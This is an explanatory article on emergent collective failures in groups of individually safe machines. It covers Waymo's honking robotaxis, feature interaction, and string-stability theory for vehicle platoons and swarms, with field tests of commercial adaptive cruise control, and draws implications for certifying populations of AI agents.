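# Emergent collective failures in vehicle platoons and robot swarms, and what they imply for certifying populations of AI agents

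## How can a group be unsafe when every member is safe?

A collective failure is harm that a group of machines causes together. It can happen even when every member is individually safe, meaning that each one meets all its safety requirements when engineers test it alone or against one partner. Traffic engineers study such failures in lines of automated cars, and roboticists study them in groups of mobile robots. Collective failure is also a concern for large language model (LLM) agents, which act through tools and may exchange messages with other agents. Regulators and manufacturers mostly approve one product at a time, so they can miss a failure that occurs only in a group.

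A small case with a known cause comes from San Francisco, where Waymo, a driverless taxi company, rented a parking lot near Second and Harrison Streets in the summer of 2024 for its cars to use between trips. Neighbours began to hear horns at four in the morning. One said in NBC Bay Area's *San Francisco neighbors say repeated Waymo honking is keeping them up* that it started with a couple of honks and got worse as more cars arrived. Waymo traced the noise to a recently added software rule that made a car honk if another car got too close while reversing towards it. KFSN's *San Francisco residents complain of late-night honking from Waymo driverless cars* (2024) explained that a human driver would do the same if someone backing out of a space had not seen them. Waymo said in a statement to CBS News' *Waymo's driverless cars honk at each other, waking neighbors* that the rule worked well in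 the city but that it had not expected so much honking in its own lots. There, cars backed into their spaces all night, next to other cars with the same rule.

Waymo needed more than one attempt to fix the honking. The first patch quietened the lot, according to The Verge's *Waymo’s robotaxi depot is still honking its San Francisco neighbors awake*, but that night several cars missed the entrance, drove into a cul-de-sac, got stuck behind one another and honked. Waymo closed the cul-de-sac to its cars. Some days later, enough cars came back at once to form a queue in the street, where the patch seems not to have applied. One car reversed towards the car behind it, which honked and backed up in turn, and so on down the line. NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix* reports at least two software updates after the trouble began on 28 July.

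### A test for an interaction failure

The honking was an interaction failure, which is a group failure caused by how agents respond to each other, with no agent breaking its own specification. An event is an interaction failure if it meets three conditions.

1. Every agent met its own specification.
2. The harm appeared at the level of the group.
3. The harm disappears when someone separates the agents and runs each one alone in the same setting.

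A Waymo car alone in an empty lot has nothing to honk at, and one next to a careless human driver honks briefly, as Waymo intended. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 794* describes the honking as a purported glitch, and an automatic classifier filed it under lack of capability or robustness. That seems wrong, because the cars detected reversing vehicles and sounded their horns, as the rule required.

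 Neither label fits a car that did what its programmers had asked of it.

It is debatable whether the cars met their specification. Vishay Nihalani, Waymo's director of product and operations, said in Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore* that the company never meant its cars to honk at each other while idling in a lot. The cars broke the specification if it includes the designers' intentions, but they followed the written rule, which is what a tester can check.

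Software engineers know this problem as feature interaction. The standard example, given in *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021), is a telephone system with call forwarding and call waiting. Each feature works when tested alone, but the two conflict when a call reaches a busy line. Engineers can usually blame a weak specification that did not anticipate the combination, though the paper treats the general problem as much bigger than that. They can rightly call the Waymo honking a requirements error too, but it would have been very hard to see before the lot filled up.

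*Causality in Configurable Software Systems* (2022) draws on a formal definition by Garvin and Cohen that resembles the separation condition. They count a fault as a feature interaction only if it necessarily arises from the interplay of several features, which excludes any fault that one feature can produce alone. Finding the responsible combination by brute force takes a lot of computation, because 20 features that can each be on or off give more than a million combinations. In a fleet of identical cars, the number of cars and their positions matter more than the combinations of features.

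Testing parts separately works for many properties. An object's weight, for example, is the sum of the weights of its pieces. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to a hazard analysis method, lists the conditions under which such reasoning holds: the parts operate independently, they behave the same alone as in the whole, no feedback loops connect them, and an analyst can examine their interactions in pairs and combine the results. In the queue outside the Waymo lot, the cars were not independent, because one car reversing caused the next to reverse. A trial with two cars would have ended after one honk and one short reverse.

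A single machine can also be unsafe when each of its parts is safe. Leveson and Thomas describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown. Sensors on the landing legs produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this noise, but nobody had put it into the software requirements, so the software treated the signals as a touchdown and cut the engines 40 metres above the ground.

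### Platoons, swarms and two kinds of requirement

Much of the evidence on interaction failures comes from platoons and robot swarms. A platoon is a line of vehicles in one lane, each adjusting its speed to the vehicle or vehicles ahead. Ordinary cars can form one if they have adaptive cruise control (ACC), which uses a car's own sensors to hold a set gap to the car ahead. Engineers usually express that gap as a time headway, the gap divided by the following car's speed. A car travelling 45 metres behind another at 30 metres per second has a headway of 1.5 seconds.

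Gain is the size of an agent's response divided by the size of the disturbance that reached it. If the car ahead slows by 1 metre per second and the follower slows by 1.1, the gain is 1.1. Such a follower looks harmless in a test with two cars, but in a row of ten such followers, the last would slow by about 2.6 metres per second. A platoon has string stability if disturbances do not grow as they pass from vehicle to vehicle.

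A robot swarm consists of many robots that act on local information, without a central planner. In *Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems*, Winfield, Harper and Nembrini describe a simulated swarm of 30 robots that surrounds an object, such as a chemical hazard. Each robot broadcasts a short message with its identity and those of its neighbours. If a robot loses contact with another and too few of its neighbours still have contact with that robot, it reacts as if it were leaving the swarm and turns round. A robot that senses the object becomes far more sensitive to lost contacts, which draws the whole swarm towards the object and around it, although no line of the program specifies the encirclement.

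Requirements for such systems come in two kinds. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as two robots colliding, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as every robot reaching its destination. A robot that never moves will not drive into anything, so it can meet the safety requirement without ever reaching its destination. Designers often enforce safety with a safety filter, which changes an agent's intended action as little as possible to keep it within safe limits, but the filter does not by itself guarantee progress.

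No finite test can refute a pure liveness property, because the required event might still happen later. Engineers therefore put a deadline on it. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama and Wilson, 2023), a proposed assurance process for swarms, gives the example of robots that store coats at public events. Every robot outside the delivery site must move at least every 100 seconds. The deadline technically makes the requirement a safety property, so a tester can detect a violation by timing the robots.

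### Four forms of interaction failure

Interaction failures can take the following forms, all of which have everyday versions.

- A growing disturbance gets larger as it passes from agent to agent. A driver on a motorway touches the brake, each driver behind brakes slightly harder than the one in front, and someone twenty cars back comes to a stop.
- In a sustained oscillation, the agents keep one another swinging, and the swings neither die out nor grow without limit. Two people shower in a house with a small boiler. Each turns up the hot tap when the water cools, which cools the other shower, and both go on adjusting.
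- Deadlock is a state in which agents block each other and none can move on, though none has failed. Four cars reach a crossing at the same moment, one from each side, and each driver gives way to the car on the right.
- Livelock is a state in which agents keep acting in response to each other but make no progress. Two people meet in a corridor and step aside to the same side, then both to the other.

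The deadlock at the crossing also requires four cars. With three, one driver has nobody on the right and goes first, so trials with two or three cars would never produce a deadlock.

Real events can mix these forms. The reversing in the Waymo queue was a disturbance that travelled down a line, and it made cars waiting to enter the lot drive away from it, which is close to livelock. Robotaxis have also blocked each other. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed this in pictures from a San Francisco power outage. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* quotes an AI specialist who thought the cars' safety systems had worked during a standoff in a narrow spot.

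### Common causes and single faulty members

Many machines can stop at once without any interaction failure. Leveson and Thomas describe a rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Customers drove the cars onto ferries and switched off the engines. When the ferries moved, the devices disabled the cars, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. No part of any car had failed. But the device would also have disabled a single rental car on an otherwise empty ferry, so the case does not pass the separation test.

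This was a common-cause failure, in which one fault or event disables many agents at once, whether or not they interact. The nuclear agency IAEA uses a similar definition for control systems in power plants. IADC's *Common Cause Failure*, an entry in a drilling-industry lexicon, reproduces an international definition, which adds that the failures "are not consequences of each other", whereas in an interaction failure they are.

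A single faulty member can also make a group fail. In the swarm of Winfield and colleagues, the worst fault was a robot whose motors had died while its radio still worked. Its neighbours stayed in wireless contact with it, and this held the swarm back. A robot that lost all power did much less harm, since the others treated it as an obstacle and went round it. Interaction spreads the damage here, but an inspector can find the fault by examining the broken robot alone.

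These failures need different remedies. For a faulty member, engineers can use better parts, detect the fault early, or remove the robot. In this swarm, it might be enough to switch off the radio of any robot whose motors fail. Identical spares help against independent faults but do little against a common cause, because it affects the spares too. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) makes this point about redundancy in general. For a common cause, engineers can remove the shared weakness or make the members differ, with separate power supplies, communication links or software.

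Neither approach would have stopped the honking in the parking lot, because a more reliable horn and a better sensor would have produced at least as much of it. Waymo had to change how its cars responded to each other, or where they met, and its first change moved the problem into the street. Some events also need more than one remedy. In the San Francisco outage, dark traffic signals affected many cars at once, and some of the stopped cars then blocked others.

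### What certification covers

Certification is a formal declaration that something meets stated requirements. Abeywickrama and Wilson treat it as part of assurance, the planned activities that give people adequate confidence in a system. Assurance also includes verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it suits its intended use. The results often go into an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. All this usually concerns one product, because a manufacturer controls its own design, can give a sample to a laboratory, and can answer for defects. The mix of vehicles on a street, by contrast, changes by the minute and may have many owners. According to Abeywickrama and Wilson, the ISO standards for service and industrial robots address the individual robot and do not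 cover safety at the level of the swarm. Leveson, who developed the method in the handbook, argues more generally that present certification rests on the assumption that losses come from component failures. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) extend the criticism to AI, arguing that good results on safety or alignment benchmarks are properties of a component, necessary but insufficient for a safe system. They count the people and organisations around a model as part of the system, so their argument applies to more than groups of agents. A population certificate would approve a stated mix and number of agents in a stated setting, rather than one agent or model.

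### Danger and delay

Winfield and colleagues point out that undesirable behaviour is not always unsafe in the ordinary sense. The honking kept people awake. A deadlock among warehouse robots mostly causes delays, and so does a wave of braking on a motorway, as long as every driver has room to slow down. The wave becomes dangerous when cars near the end of the line must brake harder than their headway allows.

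An action that is safe for one vehicle, such as stopping, can endanger other people if it blocks an ambulance or a fire engine. Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, told Fortune (2023) that its cars sometimes paused for long periods because of their safety design, while San Francisco's transportation authority kept receiving reports of blocked lanes. Later that year, campaigners against the robotaxis, quoted by Fortune (2023), accused them of blocking emergency vehicles, though this was not an official finding.

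The coat-storage example of Abeywickrama and Wilson has separate limits for collisions, for how many robots may stand still, and for speed near people. It also lists the blocking of critical paths as a hazard, so a stationary robot can count as a danger if it stands in the wrong place. Much of the research on platoons and swarms measures delay, fuel use or unfinished tasks. We need to know more about the setting before reading such results as evidence of danger, such as who else needs the road or how closely the last car is following.

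## Why does a line of cars amplify a small change of speed?

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second, and the controller of the car behind is set to keep a fixed gap of 10 metres. The first car slows quickly to 20 metres per second. The second car begins to brake a moment later, so the gap shrinks to, say, 7 metres. Matching the first car's new speed would keep the gap at 7, so the second car has to drive slower than 20 for a while to restore the gap to 10. A third car with the same controller is then following a car that has slowed by more than 5 metres per second, and it will usually slow by even more.

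Every car in this line works correctly and returns to its proper gap. The change of speed grows along the line because each car reacts late and must also restore its gap to the old length. Control engineers have turned this informal argument into a theorem, which requires the concept of frequency response.

### Gain at different rhythms

A follower is linear if doubling the input doubles its response and its responses to separate inputs add up. When the car ahead gently speeds up and slows down in a regular rhythm, a linear follower settles into the same rhythm, with some delay and swings of a different size. The gain at that rhythm is the size of the follower's swings divided by the size of the swings of the car ahead. The follower's frequency response is its gain and delay at every rhythm.

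Engineers describe the rhythm by its frequency ω, in radians per second, so one full cycle takes 2π/ω seconds. Mathematically, a tap on the brake is a sum of regular oscillations at many frequencies, each of which passes down the line with its own gain. A platoon can therefore damp one disturbance and amplify another.

### Fixed spacing always amplifies something

*Disturbance Propagation in Vehicle Strings* (Seiler, Pant and Hedrick, 2004) analyses a platoon, assuming that the vehicles are identical, have linear dynamics, use the same control law and aim to keep a constant spacing. Each car measures only its distance to the car ahead.

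The spacing error of a car is its actual gap minus the desired one. Take one frequency, and let L be the factor that turns an oscillation in a car's spacing error into an oscillation in its position. L combines the controller with the mechanics of the car. It describes a delay as well as a size, so engineers write it as a complex number, but it obeys ordinary algebra. For car number i and the car ahead of it,

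position of car i = L × error of car i

position of car i−1 = L × error of car i−1

The error of car i is the difference between the two positions, leaving out the constant spacing:

error of car i = L × (error of car i−1) − L × (error of car i)

Collecting terms gives

error of car i = T × (error of car i−1), where T = L / (1 + L)

So T converts one car's spacing error into the next car's, and its size, |T|, is the gain per car. A designer wants |T| to be below 1 at every frequency.

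A controller commands acceleration, and integrating acceleration twice gives position. An acceleration of a·sin(ωt) therefore produces a position swing of size a/ω², which is very large when ω is small. So at low frequencies L is very large and T is close to 1, and the follower copies slow movements almost exactly. At high frequencies the car responds too slowly to follow, and both L and T are close to 0. At frequencies in between, T can be large, because integrating an oscillation twice also reverses its sign. This pushes L towards negative values, and when L comes near −1, the denominator 1 + L is small.

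Careful design can keep L away from −1, but it cannot remove the amplification. Seiler and colleagues used a simplified form of a theorem by Middleton and Goodwin, which holds for every linear controller that stabilises the follower:

∫ ln|T(ω)| · (1/ω²) dω ≥ 0, over all frequencies from 0 to ∞

The logarithm of |T| is positive where the follower amplifies and negative where it damps. At high frequencies |T| approaches 0, so the logarithm is negative. Because the weight 1/ω² is always positive, the logarithm must be positive at some other frequency, where |T| exceeds 1, for the weighted total to be zero or more. A designer can flatten or move the peak, but can't bring it down to 1 with a linear controller of this type.

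A worked example by the same authors has a desired spacing of 5 metres and a lag of a tenth of a second in the engine and brakes. The gain peaks at 1.21, at a frequency of 0.93 radians per second, or one cycle every 6.8 seconds. Over ten cars, a sustained error at that frequency would be multiplied by 1.21¹⁰, or about 6.7, so 10 centimetres would grow to 67 centimetres. After twenty cars it would reach 4.5 metres, almost the whole gap.

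They also simulated six cars whose leader accelerated from rest to 20 metres per second over 12 seconds, and the last car had the largest peak error. The commands to the engine and brakes grow by the same factor T. As the platoon gets longer, either the cars at the back reach the limits of their engines and brakes or two of them may collide.

According to Seiler and colleagues, Chu had already shown in the 1970s that one simple control law could not stabilise an infinite line of vehicles, and later studies found the same for other specific laws. The 2004 result covers all linear control laws at once. It also shows that, for the platoon as a whole, the gain from disturbances on the cars to errors in the gaps exceeds any given limit if the platoon is long enough.

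### Adaptive cruise control with a time headway

Production cars with ACC increase their gap with speed instead of keeping it fixed. In the opening example, a headway of 1.5 seconds would make the desired gap 7.5 metres shorter at 20 metres per second than at 25. The follower would still lose 3 metres by reacting late, but it would not have to regain them, so it would not need to slow below 20 metres per second.

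Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, describe ACC with a standard model:

acceleration = k₁ (gap − η − h·v) + k₂ (speed of car ahead − v)

Here v is the follower's speed, η is the gap at standstill and h is the headway, which excludes the standstill gap in this model. The constant k₁ sets how strongly the car corrects its gap, and k₂ sets how strongly it corrects a difference in speed.

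To find the gain, write u for a small deviation in the speed of the car ahead and w for the resulting deviation in the follower's speed. The gap changes at the rate u − w. Differentiating the model once removes the gap and leaves

w″ + (k₁h + k₂) w′ + k₁w = k₂u′ + k₁u

For an oscillation at frequency ω, differentiating once multiplies the size by ω and shifts the oscillation by a quarter of a cycle. Differentiating twice multiplies it by −ω². Parts that are a quarter of a cycle apart combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, so Pythagoras gives

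gain² = (k₁² + k₂²ω²) / ((k₁ − ω²)² + (k₁h + k₂)²ω²)

The gain is at most 1 when the top is no larger than the bottom. After multiplying out, cancelling k₁² and k₂²ω², and dividing by ω², this becomes

2k₁ ≤ ω² + k₁²h² + 2k₁k₂h

It has to hold at every frequency, including very low ones where ω² contributes almost nothing. Dividing by k₁ then leaves a condition without ω:

k₁h² + 2k₂h ≥ 2

*Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) gives an equivalent criterion. It does not include the standstill gap η, so leaving more space between stopped cars does not improve string stability.

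The first of these two papers fitted the model to production cars. For a full-size sedan at its closest following setting, k₁ was 0.052, k₂ was 0.338 and h was 0.819 seconds. The left side of the condition is then 0.035 + 0.554, or about 0.59, far below the required 2. With these values in the gain formula, and assuming no sensor delay, the car would amplify every oscillation with a period longer than 23 seconds. The gain would peak at about 1.13, at a period of about 40 seconds. A passenger would hardly notice a 13 per cent increase spread over 40 seconds, but after ten such cars the oscillation would be 3.4 times as large.

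With k₁ and k₂ unchanged, the car would need a headway of about 2.5 seconds to meet the condition. At 30 metres per second, that would lengthen its gap from 33 to 83 metres. If the cars are 5 metres long, a full lane would then carry about 1,200 cars an hour instead of 2,900.

A controller can also meet the condition by reacting more strongly. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues simulated nine followers with k₁ and k₂ both at 0.5, for which the formula gives a boundary at a headway of 1.24 seconds. The cars overshot clearly at 0.75 seconds and followed smoothly at 3.2. But a controller that reacts strongly also reacts strongly to measurement errors, and it depends more on timely measurements.

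### What sensor delay adds

Radar and software need time to measure the car ahead and filter out noise. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues included a delay τ in the measured gap and in the speed of the car ahead, while treating the car's knowledge of its own speed as immediate. The same derivation then gives

k₁h² + 2k₂h ≥ 2 + 2τ(k₁h + k₂)

The fitted delay for the sedan was 0.948 seconds, which raises the right side from 2 to about 2.7 and the peak gain from 1.13 to about 1.28. At that gain, ten cars would multiply an oscillation at the worst frequency by almost 12. The required headway rises to about 3.5 seconds. For the more responsive controller, with both constants at 0.5, the same delay would nearly double the required headway, from 1.24 to 2.4 seconds.

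Positive values of k₁ and k₂ can satisfy the inequality only if the headway h is longer than the delay τ. The headway allows the follower to lag by h seconds on average, and the delay uses up part of that allowance before the car begins to respond.

Engines and brakes also have delays. *Benefits of V2V Communication for Autonomous and Connected Vehicles* (2018) treats this lag as unknown but bounded, since designers rarely know it exactly. It therefore defines the minimum employable headway as the shortest one that keeps the platoon string stable for every lag up to the maximum. *Parasitic actuation delay limits the minimum employable time headway* (2025) looks for a similar lower bound on headway when the engine and brakes respond after a pure delay, because most earlier work had assumed a gradual lag.

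### Broadcasting the leader's motion

If a long headway takes up too much road, the cars can exchange information. Seiler and colleagues let the lead vehicle broadcast its position to all the others. Each follower corrects both its distance from the car ahead and its deviation from its assigned place behind the leader. Slowly changing errors no longer have to pass down the line in full, because every car has a second reference that does not depend on its neighbour.

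In the example, the two corrections have equal weight and their total strength is unchanged. This halves T, so its peak falls from 1.21 to 0.605. Less than 1 per cent of an error remains after ten cars, and the gain of the whole platoon stays below a fixed bound no matter how many cars join.

Followers could also ignore their neighbours and respond only to the leader. Errors would then not travel from car to car, but if a gust slowed one car, the car behind would not respond to the closing gap. Seiler and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between error propagation and safety, with the mixed controller as a compromise. The radio network is a further drawback because losing it would affect every follower at once, a possible common-cause failure that cars relying on their own radar do not have.

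Passing messages only from each car to the next is a weaker remedy. In principle, each car could add its own gap to a running total and work out where the leader is. Farnam and Sarlette (2018), in *About string stability of a vehicle chain with unidirectional controller*, proved that such a scheme fails with fixed spacing when the channel is imperfect and the controller cannot rely on cancelling the imperfection exactly. Combined with a headway, local messages can reduce the headway needed. *Benefits of V2V Communication for Autonomous and Connected Vehicles* finds a similar effect from using information from several cars ahead.

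### Looking both ways

A car can also measure the gap behind it without a radio. In symmetric bidirectional control, each car responds equally to the gaps ahead and behind, as if springs joined it to both neighbours.

This does not scale. If a steady headwind slows every car by the same amount, the last car's only spring must stretch by some distance d to pull it along. The spring in front of the next car pulls both cars, so it stretches by 2d. In a platoon of N followers, the first gap is off by N·d, just as the first coupling of a train carries the load of all the wagons. Seiler and colleagues proved the general point for symmetric controllers without integral action (a correction that keeps building up as long as any error remains). Even a steady push on the last car alone changes every gap in the platoon.

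They left open whether integral action would solve the problem. Barooah and Hespanha showed in *Error Amplification and Disturbance Propagation in Vehicle Strings with Decentralized Linear Control* that adding it to the same vehicle model makes the platoon unstable once there are enough cars. Without integral action, the spacing errors die out as long as the leader holds a constant speed and nothing disturbs the followers. Any change in the leader's speed brings the errors back, because a long platoon behaves like a line of springs and has a slow natural oscillation. As the number of cars N grows, the frequency of this oscillation falls roughly as 1/N and its damping weakens, so the total error can grow without limit.

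### Competing definitions of string stability

Whether a remedy works depends partly on which definition of string stability it has to meet. The condition derived above, a gain of at most 1 per car at all frequencies, concerns one disturbance passing down the line. On a real road, wind, slopes and small control errors disturb every car. *Network Systems and String Stability* (2017) sets out many versions of the definition, which differ in where the disturbances enter and how their effect is measured.

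Most versions measure a signal by its energy, the integral of its square over time. *About strong string stability of a vehicle chain with time-headway control* (Farnam and Sarlette, 2018) compares three of them, each of which requires the bound to hold for every length of platoon. The table combines these results with those of Farnam and Sarlette's paper on unidirectional control, for cars that measure only the car ahead and their own speed.

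| Version | Limit on the disturbances | What must stay bounded | Fixed spacing | Time headway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L₂ | Total energy over all cars | Error of each car | Impossible | Possible |
| (L₂, ℓ₂) | Total energy over all cars | Total error of all cars | Impossible | Possible only with integral action |
| (L₂, ℓ∞) | Energy on each car separately | Error of each car | Impossible | Possible |

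The version in the second row is harder to meet because, even with a headway, the gain per car stays close to 1 at the lowest frequencies, so a very slow disturbance travels down the line almost undiminished. Each car's error is bounded, but the sum of the errors grows without limit as the platoon gets longer. Farnam and Sarlette trace this difficulty to disturbances on the leader. They consider the third version closer to physical conditions than the second, which seems right, because a driver in the fortieth car cares about the gap ahead and hardly about a sum over the whole motorway.

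Energy also doesn't reliably measure danger, because a short, deep dip in the gap between cars can have less energy than a long, shallow one and still end in a collision. *L2 and L∞ stability analysis of heterogeneous traffic* (2016) therefore regards limits on peak values as more practical. The two measures agree if a follower's response to a sudden kick never changes sign. Otherwise, a platoon may pass the energy test even though its peaks grow. Engineers still mostly use energy because it gives a simple condition on the gain at each frequency.

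Even a limit on peaks would not rule out a crash in an emergency, because the theory so far assumes that each car can brake as hard as its controller commands. *Safe Platooning under Input Constraints with Link-Wise Velocity String Stability* (2026) notes that a platoon may damp small changes of speed and still become unsafe under hard braking. From 30 metres per second, a car that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs about 19 metres more to stop than one that can brake at 8. If the car with the weaker brakes is behind, the gap in front of it has to cover that difference, whatever the car's gain.

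In simulations of up to 15 cars, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues found that a string unstable ACC system could still reduce some disturbances. Failing the test for string stability means that the platoon amplifies speed changes at one or more frequencies. How much this matters depends on how often those changes occur in traffic and how many cars follow one another.

### How far the impossibility reaches

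The 2004 theorem rests on assumptions that no real platoon meets exactly. Seiler and colleagues acknowledge that cars differ and that air drag, rolling resistance and engines are not linear. One might hope that a cleverer controller could exploit these departures from the assumptions.

*Towards a comprehensive impossibility result for string stability* (Farnam and Sarlette, 2018) ruled out most of these possibilities. The proof covers controllers that are nonlinear, change over time, respond to a few cars in front and behind, exchange local messages and even use the length of the platoon. It assumes that the cars measure only distances and speeds relative to one another, that they all follow the same rule apart from those near the ends, and that their computers update at intervals that do not shrink to zero as the platoon grows.

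The proof constructs a disturbance that such cars cannot counter. In a platoon of N cars, each car is pushed forward slightly harder than the car ahead. The difference is α/N, so no push exceeds α. All the gaps then shrink at the same rate, and the cars in the middle all measure the same thing. Because they follow the same rule, they respond identically, which does nothing to stop the gaps between them from shrinking. Only the cars near the ends are in a different position, and the effect of their responses spreads by at most a few cars per update. Until that effect reaches the middle, each gap there has shrunk by about (α/N)·t²/2 after a time t. Reaching the middle takes a time proportional to N, so the error grows to a size proportional to N, even though no push exceeds α.

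This is a demanding worst case. Farnam and Sarlette note that other researchers obtained better results by assuming that only the leader is disturbed, or that the disturbances are random. A wind that strengthens evenly from the first car to the last is hard to imagine, but the example shows that identical cars with only relative measurements cannot detect a change that appears the same in every car's measurements.

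The remedies come from relaxing these restrictions. A time headway uses extra information, the car's speed relative to the road, which is easy to measure on land with a speedometer. This information may be harder to obtain for other vehicles, and Seiler and colleagues point out that in formation flight, a distance that varied with speed would spoil the fuel savings. Strong drag would also make each car's motion depend on its speed relative to the road, but it would increase fuel use. Giving the cars different controllers helps only partly. According to Barooah and Hespanha, earlier work by Khatir and colleagues kept the spacing errors bounded in this way, but the speeds then grew without bound as vehicles joined.

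### Errors of steering

Researchers have also studied lateral (sideways) errors since 2014, though far less than spacing errors. In a tight platoon, the car ahead can block a follower's view of lane markings and obstacles. The follower can record and steer along the path of the car ahead, but then it also copies that car's errors. *Lateral String Stability for Vehicle Platoons* (Li, Darbha and Zhou, 2026) examines whether these errors shrink from car to car. It compares the cars at the same place on the road rather than at the same moment, because a kerb or a bend stays where it is while the cars reach it one after another. The paper defines a platoon as laterally string stable if the energy of each car's error is at most γ times that of the car ahead, for some γ below 1.

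Li and colleagues found that a standard steering controller using only onboard sensors cannot guarantee this. In a shorter version of the work, they sketch a counterexample in which the lead car stays exactly on its path but points slightly to one side. The follower picks up the wrong heading and leaves the path, even though the lead car had no position error.

Radio also helps with steering. In the scheme Li and colleagues propose, each car receives the intended path, the error the car ahead made at each point, and the steering correction that car had learned. This can make the sideways offset shrink from car to car. It cannot guarantee that offset and heading errors shrink together, because a car has only one steering angle to correct both, and at every frequency some combination of the two passes through unchanged. Delays matter less than in speed control, because a follower 20 metres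 behind at 10 metres per second has two seconds before it needs the information about a given spot.

The controller must also use the rate at which the previous car's error changed. Without that term, and under a mild assumption about the vehicle, the logarithm of the gain summed over all frequencies is zero, so damping at some frequencies again requires amplification at others. Li and colleagues simulated this with data from a Lincoln MKZ on a circuit with four lane changes. In a platoon of 12 cars, the energy of the sideways error at first fell from car to car and began to rise only beyond the fifth, so a trial with five cars would not have revealed the problem by that measure.

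In simulations of identical cars at constant speed, the sideways error fell all the way to the twelfth car with the term included, but rose from each car to the next with onboard sensors alone. *Robust Lateral String Stability and Error Attenuation for Heterogeneous Vehicle Platoons* (2026) extends the theory to mixed platoons. Its definition of stability allows for initial errors and separate disturbances on every car, and requires a single bound on the errors that holds for any number of vehicles. The definition does not require errors to shrink towards the back, so a platoon could satisfy it even if some cars had larger errors than the car ahead.

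## Do production cars amplify disturbances on the road?

Testing a car for string stability takes little equipment. A lead car changes speed in a planned way, one or more cars follow it using ACC, and satellite receivers record every car's position and speed. Researchers need these records because carmakers keep their control software secret. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues found that a 2015 electric luxury car was string unstable. They trace the method to Bareket and colleagues, who in 2003 tested three cars with ACC and concluded from simulations that strings of these cars would overshoot substantially.

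### Seven models from 2018

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues tested seven 2018 car models from two unnamed manufacturers. The cars ranged from a compact hatchback to a full-size SUV, and one was a hybrid. Over more than 1,200 miles (about 1,900 kilometres), the test cars used ACC to follow a lead car at either their shortest or their longest gap setting. Most tests had only one follower. The lead driver used cruise control to alternate between two speeds, to raise and lower the car's speed in steps between 35 and 75 mph, or to slow by 6 to 20 mph for five seconds.

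A test with two cars can supply the constants for a model of the follower, though it can't show a wave growing along a line. The team fitted the ACC model with sensor delay to part of the data from the gentlest oscillating test, then checked it against the rest. The fitted headways were 0.5 to 1.1 seconds at the shortest setting and 1.7 to 2.1 seconds at the longest. All seven models were string unstable at both settings.

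None of the seven car models came close to meeting the stability condition from the previous section, which requires a value of at least 2. Their fitted constants give values between 0.3 and 0.9, even without the sensor delay. The longest headway setting raised the value for every model, but by less than the extra headway alone would have. In all seven, the fitted response to a difference in speed was weaker at the longest setting than at the shortest.

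The team then checked the result on a real platoon of seven identical full-size sedans, all at their shortest following-distance setting, behind a computer-controlled car that could brake precisely. Once all eight cars were holding a steady 50 mph (80 km/h), the leader slowed quickly to 44 mph. Each follower braked harder than the car in front of it. The last one fell below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which this model's ACC operates, so the system switched off and the driver had to take over.

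A slowdown of 6 mph grew to 25 mph after seven cars, an average increase of about 23 per cent per car. If each car amplified the slowdown by the same percentage, the first follower slowed by only a little over 7 mph.

The model fitted to the two-car tests correctly predicted the instability but underestimated its size. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the last car's simulated slowdown: 21 mph in one place, about 19 mph in another (the original 6 mph plus growth of roughly 13), and a lowest speed just under 33.6 mph elsewhere, which implies a slowdown of a little more than 16 mph. On any of these figures, the last car's ACC would have stayed on.

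### Why a simulated collision is not a predicted crash

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues also simulated platoons of up to 15 cars for each model, using the same 6 mph slowdown. With the mid-size SUV at its shortest setting, the ACC disengaged in any platoon of more than four cars, whereas the hybrid hatchback got through the slowdown at every length up to 15. In some simulations the gap between two cars shrank to zero, and the team stopped the run and recorded a collision.

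They caution that real cars would not necessarily crash in the same situation. The model omits the real cars' emergency braking and a driver who might step in. It keeps adjusting the speed in proportion to the errors in gap and speed, even when the car ahead is a metre away.

The model is also least reliable in such situations. Shi and Li (2021), in *Empirical study on car-following characteristics of commercial automated vehicles*, fitted a similar model to another make of car and calculated that it describes the car well only for accelerations and decelerations of up to about 0.5 metres per second squared, which is very gentle braking. They think other mechanisms, such as drastic emergency stops, apply beyond that range. In the tests of the 2018 models, the simulated gaps were least accurate for the hybrid during short dips in speed. The average error there was about 14 per cent, and a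 model with errors of several metres cannot distinguish a near miss from a collision.

A simulated collision suggests that the normal ACC response would not slow the car in time to avoid a crash. The emergency brake or the driver would then have to prevent it, as happened several times on a test track in Hungary.

### Mixed platoons in Europe

The American platoon consisted of identical cars, but a platoon of mixed makes also amplified a disturbance in a test by AA4CC (2019), a research team at the Czech Technical University. Volunteers drove their own cars along a two-kilometre airport taxiway in December 2019. In one run, the leader slowed from 60 to 50 km/h and returned to 60 about five seconds later. Cars near the back slowed to as little as 30 km/h, then sped up to about 80, their preset cruising speed, before settling at 60. The team did not test the cars individually, so nobody knows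 how much each contributed to the amplification.

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, has run a longer series of tests. *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control* (Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues, 2021) describes a campaign in October 2019 with ten rented cars, including three Teslas, two Audis, a Toyota and a Mazda. Five were fully electric. The team drove the cars in several orders, with short, medium and long gap settings, on two tracks at the ZalaZONE proving ground in Hungary.

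The first track was a nearly flat circular area. A robotic lead car braked from 30 or 40 km/h and then accelerated back to its original speed. With short gaps, the median disturbance more than doubled between the first follower and the last. It stayed about the same with medium gaps and fell to nearly half with long ones. The order of the cars made no consistent difference.

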